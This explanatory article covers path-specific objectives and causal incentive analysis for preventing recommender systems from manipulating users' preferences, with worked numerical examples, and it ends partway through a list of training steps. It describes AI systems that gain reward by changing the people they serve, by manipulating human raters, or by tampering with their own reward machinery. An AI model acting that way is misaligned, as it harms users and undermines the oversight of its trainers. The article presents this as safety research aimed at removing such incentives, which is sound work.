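# Path-specific objectives for preventing AI systems from manipulating people

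## Why a system can gain from changing the people it serves

A path-specific objective is a way of scoring an AI system during training that gives it no credit for some effects of its actions, mostly effects on people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed the method under that name in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, for systems that could do better at their task by manipulating someone. One of their main examples was the recommender, the program that decides which posts, videos or articles a person sees next on a platform.

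Suppose the platform's engineers train a recommender to collect as many clicks as possible. It can get more clicks by fitting the posts to the user, or by changing the user. A person whose interests have narrowed to one subject is easier to predict than a person who likes a bit of everything. Nobody at the company has to intend this change, because a click counts the same either way. Farquhar and colleagues take this worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

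Whether a given system stands to gain by the second route is a question about causes, and researchers answer it with causal models.

### A causal model of a recommender

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and its arrows never form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws one with three nodes: the posts a platform shows, the user's opinion, and the clicks. Posts influence clicks along two paths, one direct and one through the user's opinion. To illustrate this with invented numbers, we can replace the user's opinion with her taste for politics, which is either mild or keen.

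The graph alone shows only which variables influence which. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and of a noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another, and once they have values the equations fix everything else. For the recommender:

- Posts: for the moment the platform tosses a coin and shows either a political feed or an apolitical one.
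- Taste: this depends on the feed and on the user's disposition, which is the noise. Half of users have a mild taste for politics whatever they see, and 20% are keen whatever they see. The other 30% become keen if they get the political feed and stay mild if they do not.
- Clicks: out of ten political posts, a keen user clicks on eight and a mild user on three. Out of ten apolitical posts, both click on five.

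An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. This is different from observing that the variable has that value. Users observed to have a keen taste for politics average about 7.1 clicks per ten posts, partly because 71% of them were on the political feed, which made many of them keen. If somebody could make every user keen, do(taste = keen), the coin would still split them evenly between the feeds and the average would be 6.5. The intervention cuts the arrow from posts to taste, so a keen taste no longer carries information about the feed.

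A counterfactual concerns how a particular case that has already happened would have gone under different conditions. Suppose Ana saw the political feed and is keen on politics. Would she have been keen if she had seen the apolitical one? *Causality: a brief introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) breaks such a calculation into three steps. The first updates the noise, here Ana's disposition, on what happened. She is either always keen or swayable, with odds of 20 to 30. The second intervenes to set her feed to apolitical. The third predicts the result. Swayable users stay mild on that feed, so there is a 60% chance that Ana's taste would have been mild. For a user the analyst knows nothing about, the chance would be 80%. The two numbers differ because the counterfactual holds Ana's disposition fixed while the feed changes. Scoring a recommendation against the tastes a user would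 have had without the system requires a calculation of this sort.

Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, we can ask how many clicks the political feed would get if users had the tastes that the apolitical feed would have left them with. Only 20% of users would be keen, so the answer is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0. We write this as $U_{T_d}$, the clicks *U* when taste *T* takes the value it would have had under the alternative feed *d* and nothing else changes.

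### When an agent gains by influencing a variable

When a trained agent rather than a coin flip chooses the feed, the graph becomes a causal influence diagram, a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are what it maximises. A decision node has no equation until the agent settles on a policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what it observes.

With these numbers, the best policy is to show everyone politics. The political feed leaves half of users keen on politics and earns 5.5 clicks per ten posts, while the apolitical feed earns 5. The political feed earns more only because it makes the swayable 30% of users keen on politics. With the tastes users would have had anyway, it would earn 4.0 (the nested counterfactual), so the apolitical feed serves those tastes better.

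Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable *X* if influencing *X* is a means to higher reward. Their formal definition requires that, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some situation and some alternative decision *d* for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is whatever the agent observes when it decides. For the recommender the two sides are 4.0 and 5.5. A more intuitive version comes from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*: imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through *X* and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the agent has the incentive.

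The definition covers only variables that the agent can influence. An earlier definition counted every variable that the agent would benefit from setting, even if it had no way to do so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. For the recommender, the current definition excludes the tastes that users had before they opened the app. Those tastes affect clicks, but no post shown later can change them. The definition also excludes mere side effects, which Carey (2024) covers with the broader term "impact incentive" in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*.

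The diagram alone shows where such incentives can arise, without computing any expectations. Everitt and colleagues proved, for diagrams with a single decision, that an instrumental control incentive over *X* is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through *X*. The "only if" half is easy to see. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, the agent can't affect *X*, and if no path leads from *X* to the reward, changing *X* doesn't affect the reward. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal.

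The graph can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. A path means that at least one set of equations fitting the graph produces the incentive, but other sets may not. Suppose users clicked on nine in ten apolitical posts, whatever their taste. The agent would then show everyone the apolitical feed, taste would make no difference to how many clicks it got, and the incentive would vanish even though the graph hadn't changed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

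Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to people's preferences in a fuller diagram of a recommender, which contains the user's original opinions, the system's model of them, the posts, the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and the clicks. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks. As a practical example, they suggest that if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, a recommender may do better by including posts that stir strong emotions.

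Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the incentive to change people exists even when the system shows a single post, because people read a post before they decide whether to "like" it. The researchers expect the effect to be stronger over longer interactions. The same structure appears when engineers train a language model on the ratings of human judges, who must read an answer before they rate it.

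None of this is evidence that any particular recommender manipulates its users, and Ward and colleagues left that question open. Incentive analysis describes what an optimal policy would gain from. Carey, Langlois and colleagues say that it predicts behaviour only imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. Real recommenders also make long series of decisions, while the theorem covers one. Analysts can hold the policy for all the other decisions fixed, but this ignores that policies adapt. They can instead treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but then they cannot tell which recommendation an incentive belongs to.

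### Delicate state

An incentive to influence something is often harmless or intended. The recommender has an incentive to influence clicks, and an autopilot has one to influence the aircraft's altitude. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world where such an incentive is dangerous. A delicate state is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Here, an agent influences a state deliberately if it has an incentive to influence that state and does so, which implies nothing about the agent's inner life.

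Both conditions matter. A company may want to limit the bandwidth its recommender's videos use, but its engineers know what bandwidth costs and can subtract that cost from the reward. They can't do the same for changes in a person's political beliefs, because there is no agreed value to subtract.

The designer decides which parts of the world count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system influence users' loyalty to the platform, on the view that it is acceptable to win loyalty by giving good service. Someone who worries about compulsive use might well treat loyalty as delicate too.

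They list five things that can make a state subtle. The first is that its possible values are not ordered, because there may be no accepted ethical ranking of them or it may be wrong to write one into a machine, as with political views. A state can also be vague, meaning that a ranking exists but designers cannot be trusted to describe it. For instance, most people would agree that being well informed is better than being badly informed, but few engineers could write a formula for being well informed.

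A state is unenforceable when the designer knows exactly what to reward but cannot ensure that the agent is rewarded that way. The standard example is the machinery that computes the agent's own reward. A designer can add a penalty for tampering with it, but after successful tampering the machinery may no longer apply the penalty.

The two remaining reasons are legal and structural, and have little to do with any difficulty in describing what is good. Rewarding an agent for its effect on a state may be illegal. For example, a trading program that earns its reward by moving an asset's market price may be committing market manipulation. Designers may also keep a state out of an agent's reward because of the agent's role in a larger system. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

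The preferences of users are subtle for the first reason and probably for the second as well.

### Why a better reward does not obviously help

The reward in the example counts clicks and does not include users' preferences. Those preferences still affect the reward, because the posts users see can change their tastes, and their tastes influence what they click. The usual response to an agent that does the wrong thing is to correct its reward, but the simplest correction, leaving preferences out, would change nothing here.

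So the designer would have to put preferences into the reward. Suppose the platform deducts two clicks, per ten posts, for each user who ends up keen on politics. The political feed now scores 4.5 and the apolitical feed 4.6, so the agent switches to the apolitical one. The fix works in this small model, but it works because someone at the platform has decided that an interest in politics is a defect. The causal path through users' tastes also remains, and it now gives the agent an incentive to turn users away from politics. If a third feed put the always-keen 20% off politics, the agent could gain by showing it to them. Farquhar and colleagues write of "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable", and would rather the agent had no systematic incentive to influence preferences at all, even towards good ones.

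Developers could instead train the system on the judgments of users or paid raters. This helps when the goal is vague, since people can often recognise a good outcome that they could not define. But they judge after seeing what the system did, so their judgments lie on a directed path from its behaviour to its reward. Ward and colleagues make the same point about scalable oversight, in which a second AI system helps the rater by pointing out errors and attempts at manipulation. This help may well make manipulation harder, but the rater's preferences still satisfy the criterion.

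This leaves three proposals, which disagree about how to treat the 30% of users whom the political feed converts. The first is to exclude from the objective any effect that comes through changed preferences. The political feed would then score 4.0, based on the tastes people would have had anyway, and the agent would gain nothing by converting anyone. The second is to penalise the agent for each user whose preferences end up different from what they would have been under a default. On the third view, both are premature, because some converted users may be glad that they came to care about politics, and a designer must first decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences have authority.

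## Measuring an effect along some causal paths and not others

To exclude the clicks that come through changed preferences, a designer needs to define how many clicks those are. Epidemiologists have the same problem when, for example, they know that giving up smoking prevents heart attacks and want to know how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable on a causal path between the treatment and the outcome. The definitions that AI designers use come from epidemiology.

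### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a platform can show a user a neutral post (*A* = 0) or an emotive one (*A* = 1). The user's preference for emotive material, *Z*, is low (0) after a neutral post and high (1) after an emotive one, so *Z* = *A*. The probability that she clicks is

$$R = 0.5 - 0.1A + 0.5AZ$$

An emotive post puts her off slightly, unless she has come to like such posts:

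| | Low preference (*Z* = 0) | High preference (*Z* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post (*A* = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emotive post (*A* = 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out four kinds of effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a paper that much of this work relies on. Each compares the emotive post with the neutral one, which is the baseline. As before, a subscript gives the conditions under which a variable takes its value.

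- The total effect, $\mathbb{E}[R_1] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]$, changes the post and lets everything else respond. Here it is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4.
- The controlled direct effect, $\mathbb{E}[R_{1,z}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0,z}]$, changes the post while holding every user's preference at one chosen value *z*. It is −0.1 for *z* = 0 and +0.4 for *z* = 1.
- The natural direct effect, $\mathbb{E}[R_{1,Z_0}] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]$, changes the post while each user keeps the preference that she would have had after the neutral post. It is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.
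- The natural indirect effect, $\mathbb{E}[R_{0,Z_1}] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]$, leaves the post neutral but gives each user the preference that the emotive post would have produced. It is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect", and Pearl later renamed it, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

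In this example the natural direct effect equals the controlled one for *z* = 0, but only because all users have the same preference at the baseline. When baseline preferences differ, the controlled effect is still measured with everyone's preference set to one value, whereas the natural effect keeps each person's preference at its own baseline. Pearl explains why this matters with the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, which may in turn change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if the side effect were removed. An experiment that gave every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, because without the side effect patients would still take different amounts of aspirin, or none, for other reasons. The manufacturer needs to disable the path from the drug to the headache and leave the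 rest of each patient's behaviour unchanged.

### Why the parts do not sum to the total

The direct effect of −0.1 and the indirect effect of 0 sum to 0.5 less than the total effect of +0.4. The difference comes from the term 0.5*AZ*, which counts only when the post is emotive and the preference is high. The natural direct effect keeps the preference low and the natural indirect effect keeps the post neutral, so neither includes this term. In Pearl's example of this, a patient takes aspirin if and only if he gets a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures him, but its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero.

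Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the reverse change, we start from the emotive post with a high preference, keep the post, and return the preference to low. The click probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, an effect of −0.5. Subtracting this from the direct effect of −0.1 gives the total effect, −0.1 − (−0.5) = +0.4. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. People's responses to posts are unlikely to be linear in this sense, because a changed preference benefits the platform by making people more likely to click on particular posts.

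This affects how a designer should remove the influence of preferences. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect would leave the emotive post with its whole advantage of +0.4, because the indirect effect here is 0. The natural direct effect of the emotive post, by contrast, is −0.1. The recommender in the previous section has the same structure. Relative to the apolitical feed, the political feed has a total effect of +0.5 clicks, a natural indirect effect of 0 and a natural direct effect of −1.0.

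### Cutting arrows

Direct and indirect effects are special cases of the path-specific effect, which Pearl defines in the same paper. The analyst chooses a baseline action, a new action, and which arrows in the graph to keep, then evaluates the model twice, using the same noise both times.

1. Set the action to its baseline value and compute every other variable.
2. Set the action to its new value and compute the variables again in causal order. Along each kept arrow, a variable receives the value from this second pass. Along each cut arrow, it receives the value from the first.

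The path-specific effect is the outcome in the second pass minus the outcome in the first. In the example, cutting the arrow from *A* to *Z* leaves the preference at 0 while the post changes to 1. The click probability is then 0.4, so the natural direct effect is −0.1. If the arrow from *A* to *R* is cut instead, the result is the natural indirect effect, which is 0.

Cutting arrows can isolate paths that holding variables constant cannot. Pearl gives an example with four variables. To make it concrete, suppose a post affects a user's mood, the post and her mood both affect whether she comments, and her mood and her comment both affect how long she stays. We want to measure how much longer she stays because the post changed her mood and her new mood led her to comment. We can't hold mood or commenting constant, because both have to change. Instead, we use the new mood and the baseline post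 in the equation for commenting, then use that result and the baseline mood in the equation for how long she stays.

The calculation therefore uses two values for her mood. Pearl noted that estimating this effect from data requires further assumptions, even if the noise terms are independent. He left open the question of which path-specific effects can be estimated.

### The recanting witness

Four years later, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered the question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the available data leave only one possible value for it. They assumed that the analyst knows the result of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph.

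Experiments cannot identify the effect if the graph contains a node *W* such that a kept path leads from the action to *W*, and both a kept path and a cut path lead from *W* to the outcome. Avin and colleagues call this node a recanting witness, because it takes the value it would have under the new action along one path and the value it would have under the baseline action along another. If the graph contains no such node and the noise terms are independent, experiments can identify the effect.

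The proof of the negative half constructs two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. We can describe the models as two populations of users, each divided into equal thirds. Each user sees either a neutral or an emotive first post and afterwards is or is not interested in politics.

- In the first population, the post matters to everyone. One third are interested only if they saw the emotive post, and two thirds only if they saw the neutral one.
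- In the second, one third are interested either way, one third are not interested either way, and one third are interested only if they saw the neutral post.

In both populations, two thirds of users are interested after the neutral post and one third after the emotive one. Each user in an experiment sees only one of the two posts, so we can't use it to tell the populations apart.

Now suppose that interested users follow a political channel, and that a user clicks on a later post if she is interested, if she follows the channel, or if a fair coin lands heads. To measure the emotive post's effect through following the channel, we keep that path and cut the arrow from interest directly to the click. Whether a user follows the channel then depends on her interest after the emotive post, while the direct influence on her click depends on her interest after the neutral post. In the first population,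 every user is interested after at least one of the two posts, so everybody clicks. In the second, the third who are never interested click only on heads, so 5/6 of users click. The baseline probability of a click is 5/6 in both populations. The path-specific effect is therefore 1/6 in the first population and 0 in the second, and no experiment can show which population the platform has.

Small differences in the graph determine whether experiments can identify a path-specific effect. Avin and colleagues describe AIDS patients on the drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, but headaches do not. Experiments can identify AZT's effect on survival when the path through painkillers is excluded, but not when the path through antibiotics is excluded,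 because pneumonia lies on both the excluded path and one that is still included.

The problem arises whenever a system makes a series of decisions that affect the same person. Farquhar and colleagues use a general diagram with four variables at each step: the action, the delicate state, the reward and the rest of the state. Suppose the delicate state is a user's preferences and the rest of the state is how often she opens the app. To score the first post without its effects through her preferences, the designer cuts the arrows into all later preferences.

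We call the state of her app habit after the first post $S_1$. The first post influences $S_1$, which influences her clicks, and both of these arrows are kept. But $S_1$ also influences her preferences one step later, because frequent visitors see more posts, and that path is cut. This makes $S_1$ a recanting witness. It would still be one if the habit had no direct influence on her preferences, as long as the system observed the habit and used it to choose the next post, because that post also influences her preferences. To score the first post, we would need to know both how often she would open the app after that post and how often the same user would open it after the default one.

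With a single step there is no such node, because the cut falls on the arrow that leaves the action itself. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the criterion with an extra "no" that reverses its meaning, but they correctly name $S_1$ as the problem.)

### An assumption that no experiment can test

Even with no recanting witness, the positive half of the result requires independent noise terms. Their role is to guarantee what statisticians call cross-world independence. For two different actions *a* and *a′*, and every value *z*,

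$$R_{a,z} \perp Z_{a'}$$

In words, whether a user would click on post *a* if she had preference *z* is independent of the preference that she would have had after the other post, *a′*. It is "cross-world" because no one can be in both situations at once. If it holds, and nothing confounds the variables in the ordinary way, we can compute the nested counterfactual from observed averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{a,Z_{a'}}] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, z]\, P(z \mid a')$$

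The 4.0 clicks for the political feed with tastes left alone, 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, came from this formula.

That calculation assumed that keen users click equally often however they became keen. Suppose instead that, on the political feed, always-keen users click on 9.5 posts out of ten and users whom the feed converted click on 7. Keen users on that feed still average 8, because 20% of all users are always keen and 30% are converted. Suppose also that the remaining half, who stay mild on either feed, would click on 8 if somebody made them keen. An experiment that assigned both feeds and tastes at random would then also find an average of 8, so every average is the same as before. But the political feed would now get 0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.3 clicks if users had the tastes they would have had on the apolitical feed, while the formula still gives 4.0.

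Robins and Richardson object to the assumption for this reason. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) explains that observing the nested counterfactual for one person would take two experiments in sequence. The first would apply the baseline treatment and record the mediator. The second would apply the other treatment to the same person, with the mediator set to the recorded value. This works only if the first treatment has no effect on the person that lasts into the second experiment. A platform seems unlikely to meet that condition when the treatment is a post that may change what someone wants.

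Defenders of the assumption have argued that it is hard to imagine a realistic case in which it fails while all the testable assumptions hold. Robins and colleagues reply with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Inside a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and participants can visit a clinic that treats a harmful side effect. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug and have no clinic. Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. This inclination affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who uses the clinic inside it. It does not affect both drug use and eyesight in either setting, so an experiment that randomised trial membership and the drug would find no confounding. But the formula can give the wrong answer when we ask how the clinic would change people's eyesight if they took the drug as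 they do outside the trial. In that case, the inclination affects both who takes the drug and who benefits from the clinic.

To see how wrong the formula might be in practice, Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, simulated knee surgery that affects quality of life partly through walking speed. In their model, a gene slows people's walking if they don't have the surgery and worsens their scarring if they do. Across 327,680 combinations of parameters that they judged plausible, with a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula was off by at most 0.04, but the effects were also small. In one case the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017.

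### Bounds and other assumptions

Without cross-world independence, an analyst can sometimes still compute a range that must contain the effect. Robins and Richardson derived such bounds for a binary mediator and a binary outcome, assuming no ordinary confounding. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data and assumptions.

The recommender fits this case if we consider a single political post, which a user either clicks or does not. On the apolitical feed, 20% of users would be keen, and 80% of all users would click the political post if they were keen. These two groups might not overlap at all, or the second might contain all of the first, so keen users contribute between 0 and 0.2 to the click probability. On the same feed, 80% of users would be mild, and 30% of all users would click the political post if they were mild. These two shares add up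 to 110%, so at least 10% of all users must be in both groups, and at most 30% can be. The click probability for the political post, with tastes as they would be on the apolitical feed, is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5. The apolitical post gets 0.5, so the political post cannot beat it, whether or not cross-world independence holds.

The bounds in this example are unusually informative. In the knee surgery case above, where the true effect was −0.055, the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they did not determine the sign of the effect. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds anyway, because wide ones show how much of a precise estimate comes from the assumptions. Other researchers have extended the bounds to mediators with more than two values, and to some graphs in which the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

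The natural direct effect can also be identified without cross-world independence if, for each person, the treatment's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. The example at the start of this section violates this assumption, because the emotive post has a direct effect of −0.1 at a low preference and +0.4 at a high one. The assumption will often fail in the same way when a system benefits from changing preferences. Even when there is a recanting witness, path-specific effects can be identified in linear models. They can also be identified in any model where a person's value of the witness under one action determines her value under the other, for example because people keep the same rank order whichever action the system takes.

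Simulated users make this much easier, because a programmer can run the same simulated person under two different conditions, with the same noise, and observe both responses. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compute path-specific effects in simulation, so their results are only as accurate as the simulator's model of people.

### Splitting a treatment into parts

Robins and Richardson proposed asking the question in terms of changes to the treatment instead. They noticed that Pearl's examples of why natural direct effects matter described such changes and never required anyone to set the mediator. They give the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in tobacco do not affect blood pressure, then the effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes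 compared with not smoking.

Smoking here consists of two parts, nicotine *N* and everything else *O*. In existing data they always occur together, because people either smoke ordinary cigarettes or do not smoke. But an experimenter could in principle change each part separately. The expected outcome with *N* = 0 and *O* = 1 describes a single possible world and involves no nested counterfactual. If there is also no confounding in this expanded model, the formula given above identifies this expected outcome from existing data. Once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale, researchers can test the formula in a trial. Effects defined this way are called separable.

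The parts are hard to find. For the emotive post, a platform would need a feature that affects clicks only by changing users' preferences, and the rest of the post must not change those preferences. An alarming headline seems a poor candidate, since it probably attracts clicks immediately as well as changing what people want to read later. If the platform found such a feature, it could test posts without it.

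Splitting the treatment does not remove the difficulty with several steps either. According to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025), separable effects no longer capture the full effect through the mediator when the treatment affects something that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In this situation, researchers often use the interventional effect instead, as described in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025). It replaces each person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw from the values people have under the baseline.

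Experiments can identify an interventional effect because it does not depend on how each person's two responses are related, but it measures something different from the path-specific effect. For the two populations above, suppose we draw the interest that directly influences clicks at random from the interest users have after the neutral post. The click probability is then 8/9 in both populations, whereas the path-specific calculation gave 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second.

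### Choosing treatments for their effect along one path

Medical researchers had already used path-specific effects to choose treatments as well as to explain them. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) starts from personalised medicine, which seeks a rule for assigning each patient the treatment with the best expected outcome given their characteristics. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) then optimised medical treatment policies for their effects along chosen paths. The designer of a recommender has a similar aim, but is choosing posts instead of treatments.

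Farquhar and colleagues cite the work as a precedent but describe its setting as a single time step with much simpler causal graphs and stronger assumptions. With one decision, researchers can cut the unwanted path where it leaves the treatment, so no later state has to take two values at once. If cross-world independence also holds, they can score every candidate policy from data on patients who each received only one treatment. A recommender that chooses hundreds of posts for the same person lacks this advantage because each post changes the state in which the system chooses the next.

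## Leaving the effect through preferences out of the objective

Suppose a recommender chooses five posts for a user before her visit begins. She sees a link to the first post, and each post she opens ends with a link to the next. If she doesn't click a link, the visit ends. The recommender's reward is the number of links she clicks. She clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5, and her first link to a panda post with probability 0.4. But reading one panda post makes her fond of pandas, and she clicks every panda link after that.

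Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, because a user who clicks the first link also clicks the other four. No mixture of the two gets more clicks, so an agent trained to maximize clicks shows panda posts.

Now suppose the platform scores the same posts using the opinions the user had when she arrived. Each panda link has a 0.4 chance of a click, and five of them get 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 clicks on average. Cat posts still get 0.97, so the agent shows cats. The platform gets fewer than half as many clicks, but it could get the others only by changing the user. If she had already been fond of pandas when she arrived, five panda posts would have got 5 clicks under either scoring method, and both agents would have shown them.

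Carey and colleagues proposed a recommender of this kind, which is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. They warned that the predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. In the example, users who get five panda posts see 2.6 panda links on average and click 2.0 of them, or 77%. A predictor trained on records of whole visits would therefore rate pandas above cats, and the agent would go back to showing pandas. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on users who have each seen a single post. This gives the correct figure of 0.4 but leaves the platform with much less data.

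### Not trying to influence someone

The agent that shows cats is not penalized for changing people's preferences. If cat posts made users dislike dogs, its score would stay the same as long as their feelings about dogs didn't affect clicks. Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish between trying not to influence preferences, which a penalty on change produces, and not trying to influence them. Suppose a friend gets the user interested in pandas. An agent that is penalized when her preferences depart from a forecast might gain by steering her back to cats. An agent with a path-specific objective would gain nothing by discouraging or encouraging the new interest.

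The main attraction of the method is that the designer does not have to decide which preferences are good, or how much change is too much. The agent can also remain useful because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it still has an incentive to raise its predicted clicks, and so to show people what they like.

"Trying" needs a definition that applies to machines. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once the same outcome were guaranteed under it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the payment, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He would still want to start it if something else were going to destroy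 the car, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

To apply this test to the recommender that shows pandas, suppose the user were certain to become fond of pandas after her first click, whatever the post was about. The recommender would then do better to open with a cat post and follow it with pandas, earning 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 clicks instead of 2.0. So by this definition, it opens with a panda post in order to change her preferences.

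Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision to its reward through that outcome. An instrumental control incentive requires the same path, so removing the path rules out both. Where the path exists, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. The recommender that shows everyone politics has a control incentive over users' tastes. But if the apolitical feed made the same users keen on politics, it would still get only 5 clicks against the political feed's 5.5, so the definition of intention does not count the conversions as intended, even though the political feed's advantage depends on them. A designer who wants to rule out this kind of behaviour does better to remove the path than to test for intention.

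### The delicate Markov decision process

Farquhar and colleagues state the problem for an agent that acts many times. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in steps and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. They then divide the state into a delicate part, $Z_t$, and a robust part, $S_t$, which is everything the designer is content to let the agent influence. At each step *t* the agent observes both parts and takes an action $A_t$. The next states are

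$$S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, Z_t, A_t, \varepsilon^S_{t+1}), \qquad Z_{t+1} = f_Z(S_t, Z_t, A_t, \varepsilon^Z_{t+1})$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. The reward can depend on the action and on both parts of the state before and after it. Farquhar and colleagues call this a delicate Markov decision process. During the visit described above, $Z_t$ is how fond the user is of pandas and $S_t$ is whether she is still on the site.

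To score an action taken at step *t*, the designer cuts every arrow from an action or a robust state to a later delicate state, which means cutting $A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$ and $S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$ for every $t' \ge t$. If the designer cut only the arrow from $A_t$ to $Z_{t+1}$, the action could still affect later delicate states indirectly, by changing how often the user opens the app and which posts the agent shows her next.

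The modified model keeps the arrows from each delicate state to the next, and from the delicate state to the robust state and the reward. The user's preferences still develop and still affect what she clicks, but nothing the agent does from step *t* onwards affects them.

### The definition and Proposition 1

The path-specific objective depends on three choices: the graph *G′* of arrows to keep, a default action $\bar a$, and a policy π for the agent's later actions. Fixing π is necessary because the theorem on control incentives covers a single decision. For given noise ε, the score of an action *a* is

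$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all rewards, and $\mathrm{SE}_{G'}$ is the path-specific effect that taking *a* instead of $\bar a$ has on that sum, in a model where π chooses the later actions.

Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes two claims about the graph with the arrows cut as above. One is that it contains no instrumental control incentive over any later delicate state. The other is that, apart from a constant, the objective equals

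$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

This is the total reward when the agent takes action *a* and then follows π, while every later delicate state has the value it would have had after the default action.

The constant comes from the definition of an effect, which subtracts the total reward under the default. This amount is the same for every candidate action, so it does not affect which action is best. For example, if we treat the choice of all five posts as one action and make cat posts the default, pandas score 0.66 − 0.97 = −0.31 and cats score 0. The agent still chooses cats, as it did when we compared 0.66 with 0.97.

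The proof of the first claim uses the graphical criterion, under which a control incentive over a later delicate state requires a directed path from $A_t$ to the reward through that state. After the cuts, the only arrow into each later delicate state comes from the previous delicate state. Following these arrows backwards leads to $Z_t$, which already had its value when the agent acted. No path therefore leads from $A_t$ to any later delicate state, so the agent has no control incentive over those states.

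The second claim follows from the two-pass calculation of path-specific effects. The cuts block every path from the new action to the delicate state, so each later delicate state keeps its value from the first pass, in which the agent took the default action. The second pass uses the new action and these delicate states to recompute the robust states, later actions and rewards as usual. The result is the total reward in the formula above.

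An agent that does best on the path-specific objective is one that would earn the most total reward in the modified model. We therefore have to look for its incentives in the modified graph, even though it acts in the real world, where posts still affect preferences. The proposition guarantees that the agent gains nothing by changing people's preferences, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent may still change them systematically as a side effect.

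### Training the agent

Experiments generally cannot show what a user's preferences would have been at every later step after a different post, because of the recanting witness. In practice, the designer replaces $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ with a forecast. Training then goes as follows:

1. Choose the default. It might be a trusted policy that the system could have followed, a rule for how preferences usually develop, or simply the assumption that they stay as they are.
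2. Forecast the delicate state at each later step under the default.
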